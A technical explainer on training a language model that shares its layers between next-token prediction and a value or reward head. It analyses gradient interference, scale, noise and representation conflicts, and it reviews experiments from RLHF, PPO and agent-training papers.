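# Training one network for both language modelling and value prediction: interference and its remedies

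## A language model with a second output for value

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Some language models have a second output, a single number that predicts the reward the text will earn. The reward might come from human ratings or from a check that an answer is correct. Developers add this output when they train a model by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards for the model's own attempts instead of examples to copy, or when they want a model that can grade text as well as write it.

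The two outputs often sit on top of the same layers, so training either one changes weights that both use. A change that improves reward prediction can make the model write worse, and vice versa. This is usually called interference. In other cases, training one output improves the other.

### From a prefix to two predictions

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose the prefix is "17 + 25 = 4" and each digit is a token. The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of transformer layers, where each position takes in information from earlier positions. The layers shared by all outputs are called the trunk. At each position, the trunk produces a vector called the hidden state *h*. The output layers use only the hidden state at the prefix's last position to predict what follows.

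One of these output layers, the language-modelling head, multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* that has a row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score (a logit), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(\text{next token} = k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h)_k$$

Here a competent model puts nearly all the probability on "2". The value head takes a weighted sum of the entries of *h* and adds a constant:

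$$v = w \cdot h + b$$

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, *v* should be close to 1 for this prefix. For "17 + 25 = 5", *v* should be close to 0, unless the model tends to correct itself.

The language-modelling head is far larger than the value head. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 36 layers, a hidden state of 1,280 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A language-modelling head for that model has about 64 million weights, while a linear value head has 1,281. The value head can only pick out a direction in *h*, so if no direction in *h* tracks the reward, the trunk has to change to supply one.

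In many models, the matrix *W* is also the table that converts input tokens into vectors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) calls this weight tying. In such a model, training the value head and everything beneath it, including this table, also changes the language-modelling head.

The value output can be built in several ways. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses a small two-layer network and maps its output into the range from −1 to 0. *Jupiter* (2025), a system for data analysis, averages the hidden states over the whole input and computes the value from that average. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) adds no new head and takes the value from a few logits of the existing one.

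### The losses

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures error. At each step, the training software computes how the loss changes with each weight (the gradient) and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The language-modelling loss applies to text that already exists. It is the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each actual token, also known as cross-entropy:

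$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Pretraining uses a huge general corpus. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers, and its loss excludes the prompt tokens.

Reward models, which score finished responses, usually learn from comparisons. A person reads two responses to a prompt *x* and picks the better one, *y*⁺, over the other, *y*⁻. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between their scores *r* into a probability that the person makes this choice, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

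$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

The logistic function σ maps a score difference of 0 to a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 to about 0.88. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four responses, and their loss reduces to this one when there are only two. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged (*Reward Model Training Demo*, a teaching page from Oakland University), so the scores have no natural zero. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by normalising the scores to mean 0 and variance 1.

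The value loss compares the value head's output at each token with the return *R*, the total reward that actually followed from that point:

$$L_{\text{value}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t - R_t)^2$$

In language-model training, most of the reward comes at the end, when the finished response is scored. Developers often subtract a small penalty at every token for the model's drift from its original version. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the value function typically predicts the return after those penalties are subtracted.

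Reinforcement learning uses the policy loss to train the model's text output. The model writes a response, and training raises or lowers the probability of each token depending on how well the response did. The raw reward is a poor guide because 0.8 may be excellent on a hard prompt and bad on an easy one. The policy loss therefore uses the advantage *A*, which is how much better the outcome was than the value head predicted. Suppose the value head predicted 0.6 at a given token. The simplest estimate of the advantage is +0.4 if the response gets a reward of 1, which makes the token more likely, and −0.6 if the reward is 0, which makes it less likely.

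The best-known policy loss belongs to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The ratio ρ divides a token's probability under the current weights by its probability when the model sampled it, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. At ε = 0.2, the gradient for a token with a positive advantage drops to zero once the token has become 20% more likely than when it was sampled. A matching limit applies to tokens with a negative advantage. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the update.

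### Two ways to train the text, one combined loss

The language-modelling loss and the policy loss train the same head and the same trunk. Until clipping takes effect, the policy gradient for a single token equals the language-modelling gradient for that token multiplied by the advantage. However, the language-modelling loss uses fixed text and raises the probability of every token in it. The policy loss uses text the model generates, which changes as the model changes, and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative advantage.

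The policy loss also depends on the value head's accuracy. A bad prediction gives a bad advantage, which can make the model's writing worse even when the two outputs share no weights. Roitman therefore advises starting a new value head near zero, since large random values produce huge advantages and unstable updates. Lambert's example code treats the advantage as a constant in the policy loss, so that loss sends no gradient into the value head. For these reasons, an experiment in which a value loss harms next-token prediction on fixed text is weak evidence about a model under PPO, and a PPO result is equally weak evidence about pretraining.

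When one network carries both outputs, training minimises a weighted sum:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda L_{\text{value}}$$

Here the text loss is either the language-modelling loss or the policy loss, and λ sets how much the value loss counts. In a reward model the pairwise loss stands in for the value loss. With an untied *W*, the text loss updates the language-modelling head and the trunk, and the value loss updates the value head and the trunk. The trunk is where they meet:

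$$\nabla_{\text{trunk}} L = \nabla_{\text{trunk}} L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, \nabla_{\text{trunk}} L_{\text{value}}$$

Schulman and colleagues write that a shared network requires a summed loss of this kind, to which they add a term that encourages exploration. Their robotics tests used separate networks for the policy and the value function, so the weight on the value loss did not matter.

### Where the arrangement occurs

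The most familiar case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model trained on human comparisons scores a language model's responses, and a policy loss trains the language model, called the actor. A second predictor, the critic, estimates at each token how much reward the response will receive. The critic can be a value head on the actor's trunk. The TRL library has a class for this, which returns next-token logits and a value for every token.

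Many RLHF systems keep the value function in a separate network, though. Lambert describes the value function in PPO as an additional copy of the model, alongside the policy, the reward model and a frozen reference. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) started its separate critic from the same pretrained weights as the actor, with a new random output layer. *VinePPO* (2024) describes a similar practice of starting the critic from the fine-tuned policy, or from the reward model when one exists. Other methods, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), don't use a critic. Whether the critic is shared or separate, developers normally need it only during training and use just the text output afterwards.

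Reward models reverse the priority, because their purpose is to produce a score. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) describes a model with both a reward head and a language-modelling head. A ranking loss trains the scores, and a language-modelling loss trains the model to imitate the preferred answers. A verifier, which judges whether a solution is correct, can be built the same way. The language-modelling loss is included for its effect on the trunk, and nobody may ever read text generated by such a model.

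A value head can also be present from the start of pretraining. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried this among several other methods, using models of 124 million parameters trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards. Automatic scorers gave each sentence or line a reward, for example for the absence of toxic language. A linear value head learned to predict these rewards and shared all the layers below it with the language model. The text loss falls between the two main kinds, because it was a language-modelling loss on existing text but weighted each token in proportion to exp(*A*/β), where β is a constant. This weight is always positive, so the model still learned to imitate low-reward text, only less strongly.

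Tree search uses both outputs together. The model proposes several next steps in a solution, scores the partial solutions, and extends the promising ones. In *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), the model that proposes steps and the model that scores them are identical except for their final layers, and the value loss applies only at the last token of each step. Interference is especially visible in tree search because worse text gives the search poorer candidates, and worse value predictions lead it to extend the wrong ones.

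### Why share a network at all

The most obvious reason to share one network is to save memory and computation. A separate critic of the same size roughly doubles the number of weights in training. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), a robotics study, a separate critic earned similar rewards but trained 35% slower and used 83% more memory. A shared trunk also produces both outputs in one forward pass, which matters most in search, where the system has to score every candidate. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a robotics competition, adds that there is only one model to train, serve and keep track of.

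The other reason is that the two tasks may need the same knowledge. Judging whether a half-finished proof will succeed takes much of the same understanding as continuing it. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) argues that features learned for either objective can help the other. It found sharing critical for agents that learn video games from images, but notes that sharing is often unnecessary when the input is simpler. The argument is probably also weaker for language models, because a separate critic that starts from a pretrained model already has rich features.

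Ziegler and colleagues had hoped for this benefit when they tried to put the reward model and the policy into one network. They expected reinforcement learning to help train the reward model, and thought joint training might keep it strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. Several attempts failed. They had at most 60,000 human-labelled samples for the reward model but 2 million episodes for the policy, so performing well on both tasks meant repeating the small dataset until the reward model overfitted. Even with balanced data, the gradients of two objectives can differ in scale and direction, as *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes.

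Several remedies restrict which weights the value loss can change. One is to freeze the whole pretrained model, keeping its weights fixed while an attached value head learns. Training the head then cannot damage the model's text, but the head can use only the information already in the hidden state.

A stop-gradient passes the hidden state forward to the value head but blocks the gradient during backpropagation. *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation system for industrial robots, uses one so that the policy loss trains the shared layers while the value loss trains only the value head.

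A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is the product of two thin, trainable matrices, added to a frozen weight matrix. *Jupiter* freezes all the language model's original weights and trains only such adapters and a value head.

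## How two losses conflict in shared weights

When a model trains on the combined loss, each step updates the trunk using the sum of the two losses' gradients. The text loss may then fall more slowly than it would if the model trained on that loss alone, or even rise. For a small step, the two gradients determine which happens.

### The effect of one joint step

Let $g_T$ be the gradient of the text loss with respect to the trunk's weights θ, and $g_V$ the gradient of the value loss. With learning rate η, plain gradient descent changes the weights by

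$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(g_T + \lambda g_V)$$

For a small step, the change in the text loss is approximately the dot product of its gradient with this movement (multiply matching entries and add the results):

$$\Delta L_{\text{text}} \approx g_T\cdot\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\big(|g_T|^2 + \lambda\, g_T\cdot g_V\big)$$

The first term is how much the text loss would fall if the network trained on it alone, and the second is the effect of adding the value loss. The value loss makes the text loss fall faster if the dot product is positive and slower if it is negative. In the negative case, a large enough λ makes the text loss rise.

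Suppose the trunk has only two weights, with $g_T = (1, 0)$ and $g_V = (-3, 4)$. The gradients have lengths 1 and 5 and their dot product is −3, so the cosine of the angle between them is −3/5 = −0.6. The text loss changes by −η(1 − 3λ), and the value loss changes by −η(25λ − 3).

| λ | Change in text loss | Change in value loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0η | +3.0η |
| 0.1 | −0.7η | +0.5η |
| 0.2 | −0.4η | −2.0η |
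| 1/3 | 0 | −5.3η |
| 0.5 | +0.5η | −9.5η |

At λ = 0.1 the text loss falls 70% as fast as it would alone, and it rises when λ exceeds 1/3. The text gradient pushes the value loss up when λ is below 0.12. Both losses fall only between 0.12 and 1/3. For a negative cosine *c*, this range runs from $|c|\,|g_T|/|g_V|$ to $|g_T|/(|c|\,|g_V|)$, so it narrows as the gradients become more opposed and disappears when they point in exactly opposite directions. The gradients also change from batch to batch, so a fixed λ can be inside the range at one step and outside it at the next.

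The formula applies only to the trunk. An untied language-modelling head receives no value gradient and keeps improving, which can hide a decline in performance in the layers below.

A rise in the text loss means different things in language modelling and in policy training. The language-modelling loss, measured on held-out text, directly measures how well the model predicts that text. The policy loss depends on the model's latest samples, and its level does not reliably indicate their quality. During policy training, a conflict with the value loss reduces the reward improvement from that batch.

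The first-order formula also ignores curvature. In the example, the text loss has zero slope in the second weight, so the formula predicts no change from moving that weight. Suppose, though, that the text loss has a curvature (second derivative) of 2 in that direction, and take η = 0.1 and λ = 0.3. The formula predicts that the text loss will fall by 0.01. However, the second weight moves by 0.12, which adds ½ × 2 × 0.12² = 0.0144, so the text loss rises by about 0.004. A large value gradient can therefore raise the text loss even when it is at right angles to the text gradient.

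Developers also rarely use plain gradient descent. AdamW, a common optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes updates largely insensitive to the magnitude of the gradient. Doubling the sum of the two gradients therefore changes the update little, but doubling λ still matters because it changes the proportions in which they mix. Because each weight has its own divisor, the step also points in a different direction from the raw gradient, so the cosine no longer determines exactly whether the text loss falls.

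### Direction

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published measurement of the cosine between the gradients of a text loss and a value loss in a language model. It is therefore unknown how often or how strongly the two gradients oppose each other.

The most direct measurement comes from *CASA* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2021), which trained Atari agents whose policy and value outputs shared a backbone. It tracked the cosine between the update that improves the policy and the update that corrects the value estimates. The cosine was positive on average throughout training, both for PPO and for an algorithm that learns mainly from values. To first order, the two objectives therefore tended to help each other in these games.

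Xiao and colleagues then redesigned the outputs to better align the gradients. In tests on Breakout and Qbert, designs that blocked one gradient path had higher cosine similarity between gradients and higher scores than matching designs that left it open. The designs also differed in how they computed values, so better alignment may not fully explain the higher scores.

For language models, the closest measurement compares two ways of training text output, neither of which involves a value head. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) tracked a conflict ratio between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO while a model trained on both. The ratio stayed close to 0.5 throughout, which the paper interprets as persistent conflict. If the ratio counts disagreements in sign, this result is less alarming, because two unrelated gradients would also disagree on about half of the weights.

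There is also a theoretical reason to expect different cosines for the two kinds of text loss. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) assumes that the gradient of each response's log-probability is a large common part μ plus a smaller part ε specific to that response. Supervised fine-tuning averages these gradients, so μ survives, and the gradients of two different tasks remain partly aligned. Reinforcement learning instead weights each response by its advantage. If the advantages in a group add up to zero, as they do in GRPO, the common part cancels:

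$$\sum_i A_i(\mu + \varepsilon_i) = \mu\sum_i A_i + \sum_i A_i\,\varepsilon_i = \sum_i A_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

The analysis compares one text task with another, but the same reasoning may apply to a value loss, whose gradient weights each example by its prediction error. If a new head's predictions are all too low, the errors have the same sign, and any part of the gradient shared across examples survives averaging. Once the predictions are right on average, the errors have mixed signs and much of that shared part cancels. The cosine with the text gradient could therefore change during training, and it could be quite different for a language-modelling loss and a policy loss, though nobody seems to have tested this.

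Even a measured cosine between gradients may be a poor guide to the final result. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, using a small transformer with 3.2 to 6.7 million parameters. It learned to draw a 5 × 5 grid of coloured cells from a description and to answer questions about such grids. Both tasks used next-token prediction and shared every weight. Across 63 training runs with different data mixtures and methods of combining the gradients, conflict early in training had a correlation of only −0.20 with the final score, and the 95% interval included zero. With one method, the model failed completely at drawing, yet its average cosine was 0.002, almost the same as the 0.001 from simply adding the gradients. Training loss predicted the final score much better, with a correlation of −0.93.

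The same team removed the conflicting part of the drawing gradient at every step. The final score changed by 0.002, far less than the spread of 0.037 between random seeds. This is weak evidence because the conflict was tiny to begin with, and removing it only lowered their measure from 0.005 to zero. The experiment shows that removing a negligible conflict had no detectable effect, but it doesn't show what would happen at a cosine of −0.6. It is a good reason to measure the loss on held-out text directly instead of inferring damage from cosines.

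### Scale

The lengths of the gradients matter as much as the angle between them. In the two-weight example, a value gradient ten times as long would lower the threshold for λ from 1/3 to 1/30. When the lengths differ, one objective can dominate the shared weights while the other makes little progress. *Mix and Mask Actor-Critic Methods* (Huh, 2021), a study of a simulated cart balancing a pole, treats this as a separate problem from interference.

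With a squared-error value loss, the balance between the two losses depends on the units of the reward. If every reward is multiplied by 10, the errors grow tenfold, and so do the value head's weights once the head has learned the new scale. The gradient that reaches the trunk is a product of the errors and these weights, so it grows a hundredfold. The language-modelling loss does not depend on the units in this way, because its gradient with respect to each logit always lies between −1 and 1. A policy loss with normalised advantages does not change with the units either. A value of λ that suits rewards between 0 and 1 may therefore be a hundred times too large for rewards between 0 and 10.

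A newly added value head creates a different imbalance. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, a method for training language models with a critic, worked out where its gradient goes. For a linear head $v = w\cdot h$, an error $e = v - R$ and a loss of ½*e*², the gradients are

$$\nabla_w = e\,h, \qquad \nabla_h = e\,w$$

The head's gradient is proportional to the hidden state *h*, while the gradient entering the trunk is proportional to the head's weights *w*, which are usually tiny in a new head. If *h* has 2,048 entries of size about 1, its length is about 45. Shen and colleagues initialise the head's weights randomly with a standard deviation of 1/2,049, so *w* has a length of about 0.022. The head's gradient is then about 2,000 times as long as the gradient entering the trunk, although the trunk's layers can enlarge or shrink that gradient as it passes back through them.

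Their measurements on a 35-billion-parameter model are consistent with this. During the first 10 critic updates, the value head accounted for more than 99% of the squared gradient norm, although it had only 2,048 parameters. However, the critic was a separate network trained without a text loss, and its attention layers were frozen, so the figure compares the head with only the unfrozen part of its trunk.

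This becomes a problem with gradient clipping, a standard safeguard against oversized steps. If the length of the whole gradient exceeds a threshold, clipping shrinks every entry by the same factor. Suppose the total length is 14, close to the average that Shen and colleagues recorded early in training in their clipping tests. If the head holds 99% of the squared length, the trunk's part has a length of 1.4. A threshold of 1 shrinks that to 0.1, even though most of the excess length comes from the head. A threshold of 10 shrinks it only to 1.

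They raised the critic's threshold from 1 to 10 for this reason, which reduced the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5%. The final value loss was 0.20 with either threshold and with no clipping. This may be because an optimiser such as AdamW largely cancels the effect when clipping shrinks nearly every gradient by a similar factor. The head's starting weights made more difference. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the value loss averaged 0.72 over the first 20 steps, compared with 0.45 for much smaller starting weights. By the end, the losses were 0.24 and 0.21.

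In a network that also writes text, the same clipping would apply to the text gradient. A text gradient of length 1 would pass a threshold of 1 unchanged on its own, but alongside a value-head gradient of length 14 it would shrink to about 0.07. This would slow training on text without pushing it in a wrong direction, and an optimiser that rescales its steps would again undo part of the slowdown. Clipping the two heads and the trunk separately would avoid the problem.

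A small starting *w* also keeps most of the value loss from reaching the shared trunk at first, because the trunk's gradient is *e·w*. This gradient grows as the head learns. Large random starting weights send large gradients into the pretrained layers from the start, which can distort useful features.

The text side has a similar imbalance. *When to Stop Reusing* (2026) shows that under a policy loss, the gradient of the language-modelling head is large relative to those of the intermediate layers, especially for tokens the model gave a low probability. The total gradient length for each loss is therefore a poor measure of how strongly that loss affects the trunk, and a useful comparison has to leave out both heads.

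### Noise

A training step uses a small batch of examples, so its gradient is the true average gradient plus random error. The error in the value gradient has a dot product with the text gradient that averages zero, so to first order it does not change the expected text loss. But it still moves the shared weights randomly, and where the text loss curves upward, movement in either direction tends to raise it. The expected increase grows with the square of the learning rate, of λ and of the size of the error.

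Aitchison and Sweetser (2022) demonstrated the effect in *DNA* with a toy problem, which was to learn sin(5*x*) and cos(5*x*) from noisy examples with *x* between −π and π. They fixed the standard deviation of the noise at 1 for the cosine and varied it from 0.1 to 100 for the sine. They compared a joint network with two outputs to two separate networks with about the same total number of weights, and scored both setups against the noise-free curves over 100 random seeds.

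When the sine had little noise, the joint network learned the cosine as well as the separate network did. As the noise increased, the joint network's cosine predictions eventually got worse, while the separate network's did not. The two functions and the cosine's own data had not changed, so the damage must have come from the shared layers. The effect appeared in networks with three layers of weights but not two, a difference that does not follow from the curvature argument alone. The result shows that noise can spread between tasks, but both tasks are simple regressions, so it does not establish how much this matters in a language model.

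They also measured gradient noise in PPO-style training on three Atari games, using separate policy and value networks. For a single example, the random part of the gradient was 220.5 times as long as the true gradient for the policy loss and 17.5 times as long for the value loss. Averaging over a batch of *B* examples divides this ratio by √*B*, so the policy would need about 159 times as many examples as the value function to reach the same ratio. In their tuning, the best batch size was 2,048 for the policy, the largest they tried, and 256 for the value function, the smallest.

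On these games, the policy loss probably harmed the value function. Long responses may make a language model's policy gradient noisy too. For rewards in a fixed range, Wei and colleagues derived an upper limit on policy-gradient noise that grows in proportion to the number of actions, and in a language model every token is an action. They also measured more noise in longer episodes on two simulated control tasks, using separate critics.

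With a language-modelling loss, the order may be reversed. The value loss is probably the noisier of the two, although this is an inference from how the losses work. A text of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 different targets for next-token prediction, but if the only reward comes at the end, the value head gets the same target at every position. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) also notes that neighbouring prefixes differ by only one token, so their value gradients are similar and many of the updates are redundant. An unlucky return therefore pushes the weights in much the same direction at every position, and averaging over tokens removes little of the error.

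Noise also makes real conflicts hard to see. Wei and colleagues give an approximation for the average cosine between a batch gradient and the true gradient. For an unbiased estimate it is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where ν is the square of the noise ratio above. With the Atari figures and a batch of 2,048, this is about 0.20 for the policy and 0.93 for the value function. If the two errors are independent, the cosine between the batch gradients shrinks by both factors, so a true cosine of −0.6 would show up as about −0.11. The near-zero cosines in the coloured-grid experiment could be partly due to this, because Jiang and colleagues computed them on a fixed set of only 64 examples.

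### Needed information

The two outputs can also conflict because they require different information from the hidden state. Consider the prefixes "17 + 25 = 4" and "17 + 25 = 5". A model might reasonably predict "2" as the next digit for both, so the next-token loss does little to separate their hidden states. The value head needs them to be separate, because only the first prefix can lead to a correct answer. If the hidden state were a single number, one output would have to be less accurate. With thousands of numbers, the hidden state can represent the next digit and the correctness of the answer along different directions.

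*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* examines what an actor and a critic learn when they no longer share layers. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, each with many generated levels, and estimated how much information the learned features carried about several quantities. The table shows the changes for PPO relative to a shared representation.

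| Information in the features about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

A critic gains by recognising which level it is in, because future reward depends on the level, for instance on how much of it remains. An actor that relies on the same information may learn moves that work only on the training levels. Garcin and colleagues proved that an upper limit on the gap between training and test performance grows with the amount of information about the level in the actor's features, although a high limit does not make overfitting inevitable.

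The separate actor also gained information about future reward, although it was not trained on a value loss. The critic still influenced the actor through the advantages, and the agents ended up collecting game experience that contained more information about value. The fraction of this information that the actor's features captured did not change significantly, so the gain came from the data. Separate networks therefore remove the conflict in the weights, but not the critic's influence on what the actor learns.

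They argue from results like these and a theoretical analysis that a shared representation generally cannot be optimal, or even nearly optimal, for both actor and critic. Their example is a robot inspecting parts on an assembly line. To act well, it needs to know only whether the current part is defective, but to predict its future reward, it also needs to know how many parts are left. Two situations can have the same value and still require opposite decisions, so features that contain only the value are not enough to choose an action.

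The argument depends on a strict definition of an optimal representation, which must allow the lowest possible loss and be as compressed as possible, with no distinctions that the task does not require. A larger representation that holds both kinds of information fails this test, but it could still serve both outputs perfectly well. The theoretical claim is therefore weaker for a language model with spare room in its hidden state. The experiments on Procgen partly address this objection, because separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. Lack of capacity was probably not the only problem there, but the comparison does not show whether the rest came from the need for different information, from noise or from opposing gradients.

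Specialisation may also depend on the task. Huh compared 100 trained models with untrained ones on the cart-and-pole problem and found that the features of separate policy and value networks became more similar during training, particularly in the middle layers. The input is only four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed), and both networks probably need all of them.

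The prompt is the closest equivalent of a game level in language-model training. A critic benefits from recognising hard prompts, and Shen and colleagues found that their critic's predictions before the first token tracked how often the model succeeded. When a model is trained with a policy loss on a small set of prompts, features that identify individual prompts could encourage it to memorise answers, much as level information does in Procgen. This is less of a concern for next-token prediction on a large corpus, because the model needs detailed information about the preceding text anyway.

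## Measured harm to text generation when a value loss shares the network

Only a few published experiments compare a shared value head with a separate value network while training all the weights of a language model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that separate networks led to higher reward. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference in how often language-model agents completed their tasks, although its shared model also had an extra loss. Both teams trained the text output with a policy loss. The closest evidence for the language-modelling loss is the pretraining experiment by Korbak and colleagues, which changed several other things along with the value head.

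### The shared network of 2019

Stiennon and colleagues revised the method of Ziegler and colleagues, who had put a value head on the policy's trunk and trained both with PPO. At each token, the value head learned to predict the remaining reward. The reward model was still a separate network, so this setup differs from the failed attempt to merge the policy with the reward model.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces the original code, reports that the value head's weights and bias all started at zero. The value loss therefore sent no gradient into the trunk in the first update, and its influence grew slowly after that. Adam-type optimisers move each weight by roughly the learning rate per update, and the learning rate was 0.0000141 in the runs that trained a writing style. After 100 updates in a constant direction, the head's weight vector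 would have a length of about 0.05, whereas the reward model's head started with random weights of length about 1.

Ziegler and colleagues also shifted the reward so that text from the original model averaged 0. A head that predicted 0 everywhere was therefore right on average at the start, and its errors became mostly positive only as the policy improved. Both choices should have limited the early damage, though nobody seems to have tested either one separately.

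The shared network did learn to write vividly descriptive continuations, and human raters preferred them to the original model's 86% of the time. There was no version with a separate value network for comparison, so this figure cannot measure any harm from sharing.

Another of their tests gives a rough limit on lasting damage. For a 124-million-parameter model, they used an automatic sentiment score as the reward, which allowed them to estimate the best result any policy could achieve. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model ρ, the best policy is

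$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

After 2 million training episodes, PPO was still well short of this optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. If the value loss was interfering with the policy in this task, it probably slowed learning more than it limited the final result. However, the task was easy, because each continuation was only 24 tokens long and the reward depended almost entirely on its tone.

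### The 2020 comparison

Stiennon and colleagues trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Their value function was a transformer the same size as the policy and shared no weights with it. They wrote that this stops value updates from "partially destroying the pretrained policy early in training". In an appendix, they compared this design with a shared network like the one from 2019 and found that separate networks clearly earned more reward. They showed this in a graph but gave no numbers.

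This is good evidence that separate networks worked better in their system. It is weaker evidence for their explanation, because they measured reward and not damage to the text. A shared network could also get less reward because its value predictions were worse, which would make the policy's advantage estimates less accurate. They could have tested for damage directly by tracking the next-token loss on human-written summaries during the first few hundred updates. The comparison also included no human ratings, so it is unclear whether a reader would have noticed the difference.

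The penalty for drift makes reward harder to interpret because it applies whatever caused the drift. If value updates scrambled some of the policy's probabilities, the policy loss would push them back, and the damage might appear as slower progress instead of garbled text. Even garbled text wouldn't prove that the value loss caused the damage. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty, their model repeated a few meaningless words, which they attributed to optimising the reward without a constraint.

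Two runs with the same penalty can also drift by different amounts. Ziegler and colleagues found that this happened across random seeds and made models hard to compare. A policy that drifts further can usually earn a higher score from the reward model, so a fair comparison of shared and separate networks would match them on drift or report drift alongside the reward.

### Separation or a better start?

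Stiennon and colleagues normally initialised their separate value network from the trained reward model, and they listed this as an advantage of separation. A value head on the policy's trunk has to start from the supervised model, which has learned to write summaries but not to judge them. They do not say how they initialised the separate network in their comparison. If they followed their usual procedure, the two setups differed in their starting weights as well as in whether the policy and value function shared a network.

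Starting the value network from the reward model could matter a great deal. The reward model was trained on tens of thousands of human comparisons, and its trunk contains features that distinguish good summaries from bad ones. It was trained to score only finished summaries, so its predictions halfway through one may be poor at first. Even so, the value network has much less to learn, and its early predictions should be more accurate. This would improve the advantage estimates used to train the policy, even if value updates never damaged a shared trunk.

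The two explanations are connected because a shared trunk that lacks the necessary features has to develop them during PPO, and those changes might harm the text. Starting from the reward model removes the need for such changes, but the value network can start there only if it is separate from the language model.

Testing a separate value network that starts from the supervised model would help to distinguish the explanations. Separation would account for the gain if this network performed as well as the one that started from the reward model, whereas the starting weights would account for it if the network performed no better than the shared one. Size could still contribute to any gain over the shared network, because separate networks have about twice as many weights. The Procgen results of Garcin and colleagues suggest that separation can help without a pretrained critic and that extra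 size does not explain the whole benefit, but their agents learned to play games from images.

Comparing the human ratings from 2019 and 2020 does not isolate the effect of sharing the network either. Between the two projects, the team moved to larger models, collected feedback in large batches and trained its raters more carefully, all of which could have improved the summaries.

Current software supports both shared and separate networks for the policy and the value function. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* gives the actor and the critic separate groups of settings. Hugging Face's TRL library has a class that attaches a value head to the language model, and its *PPO Trainer* documentation lists both the 2019 and the 2020 code among its references. Roitman describes a shared transformer body as common and a completely separate critic as the alternative. Some recent systems share the trunk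 but prevent the value loss from training it. In *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a method for training agents, a two-layer value head takes the policy's hidden state as input through a stop-gradient.

### Agents trained with shared weights

Liang and colleagues let the value loss train the whole model. They used Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on two multi-turn tasks. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores by typing commands, and in WebShop it searches for a product that matches a request.

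Their model has no separate value head. They reserve two vocabulary entries that the model can never generate and use the difference between their logits as the value. Each logit is the product of a row of the language-modelling matrix *W* and the hidden state *h*, so this amounts to a linear value head:

$$v = \frac{(W_{+} - W_{-})\cdot h}{\tau}$$

Here $W_+$ and $W_-$ are the rows for the two reserved entries, and τ is a constant. The model predicts a value twice per turn. The prediction before its response estimates the reward still to come (*V*), and the one after the response takes into account what it has just written (*Q*). Only *V* enters the advantages. The combined loss is

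$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + 0.1\,L_V + 0.1\,L_Q$$

plus a small term that encourages exploration. The team compared this method with PPO using a separate critic, under the same learning rate and the same number of training steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with the mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

| Model size | ALFWorld, separate critic | ALFWorld, shared model | WebShop, separate critic | WebShop, shared model |
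|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 93.0 ± 1.1 | 94.6 ± 1.4 | 65.6 ± 2.7 | 66.0 ± 1.5 |
| 7 billion | 95.8 ± 1.2 | 96.1 ± 1.1 | 82.3 ± 2.2 | 83.6 ± 1.9 |
| 14 billion | 97.9 ± 2.3 | 98.7 ± 0.5 | 84.8 ± 1.8 | 84.4 ± 0.8 |

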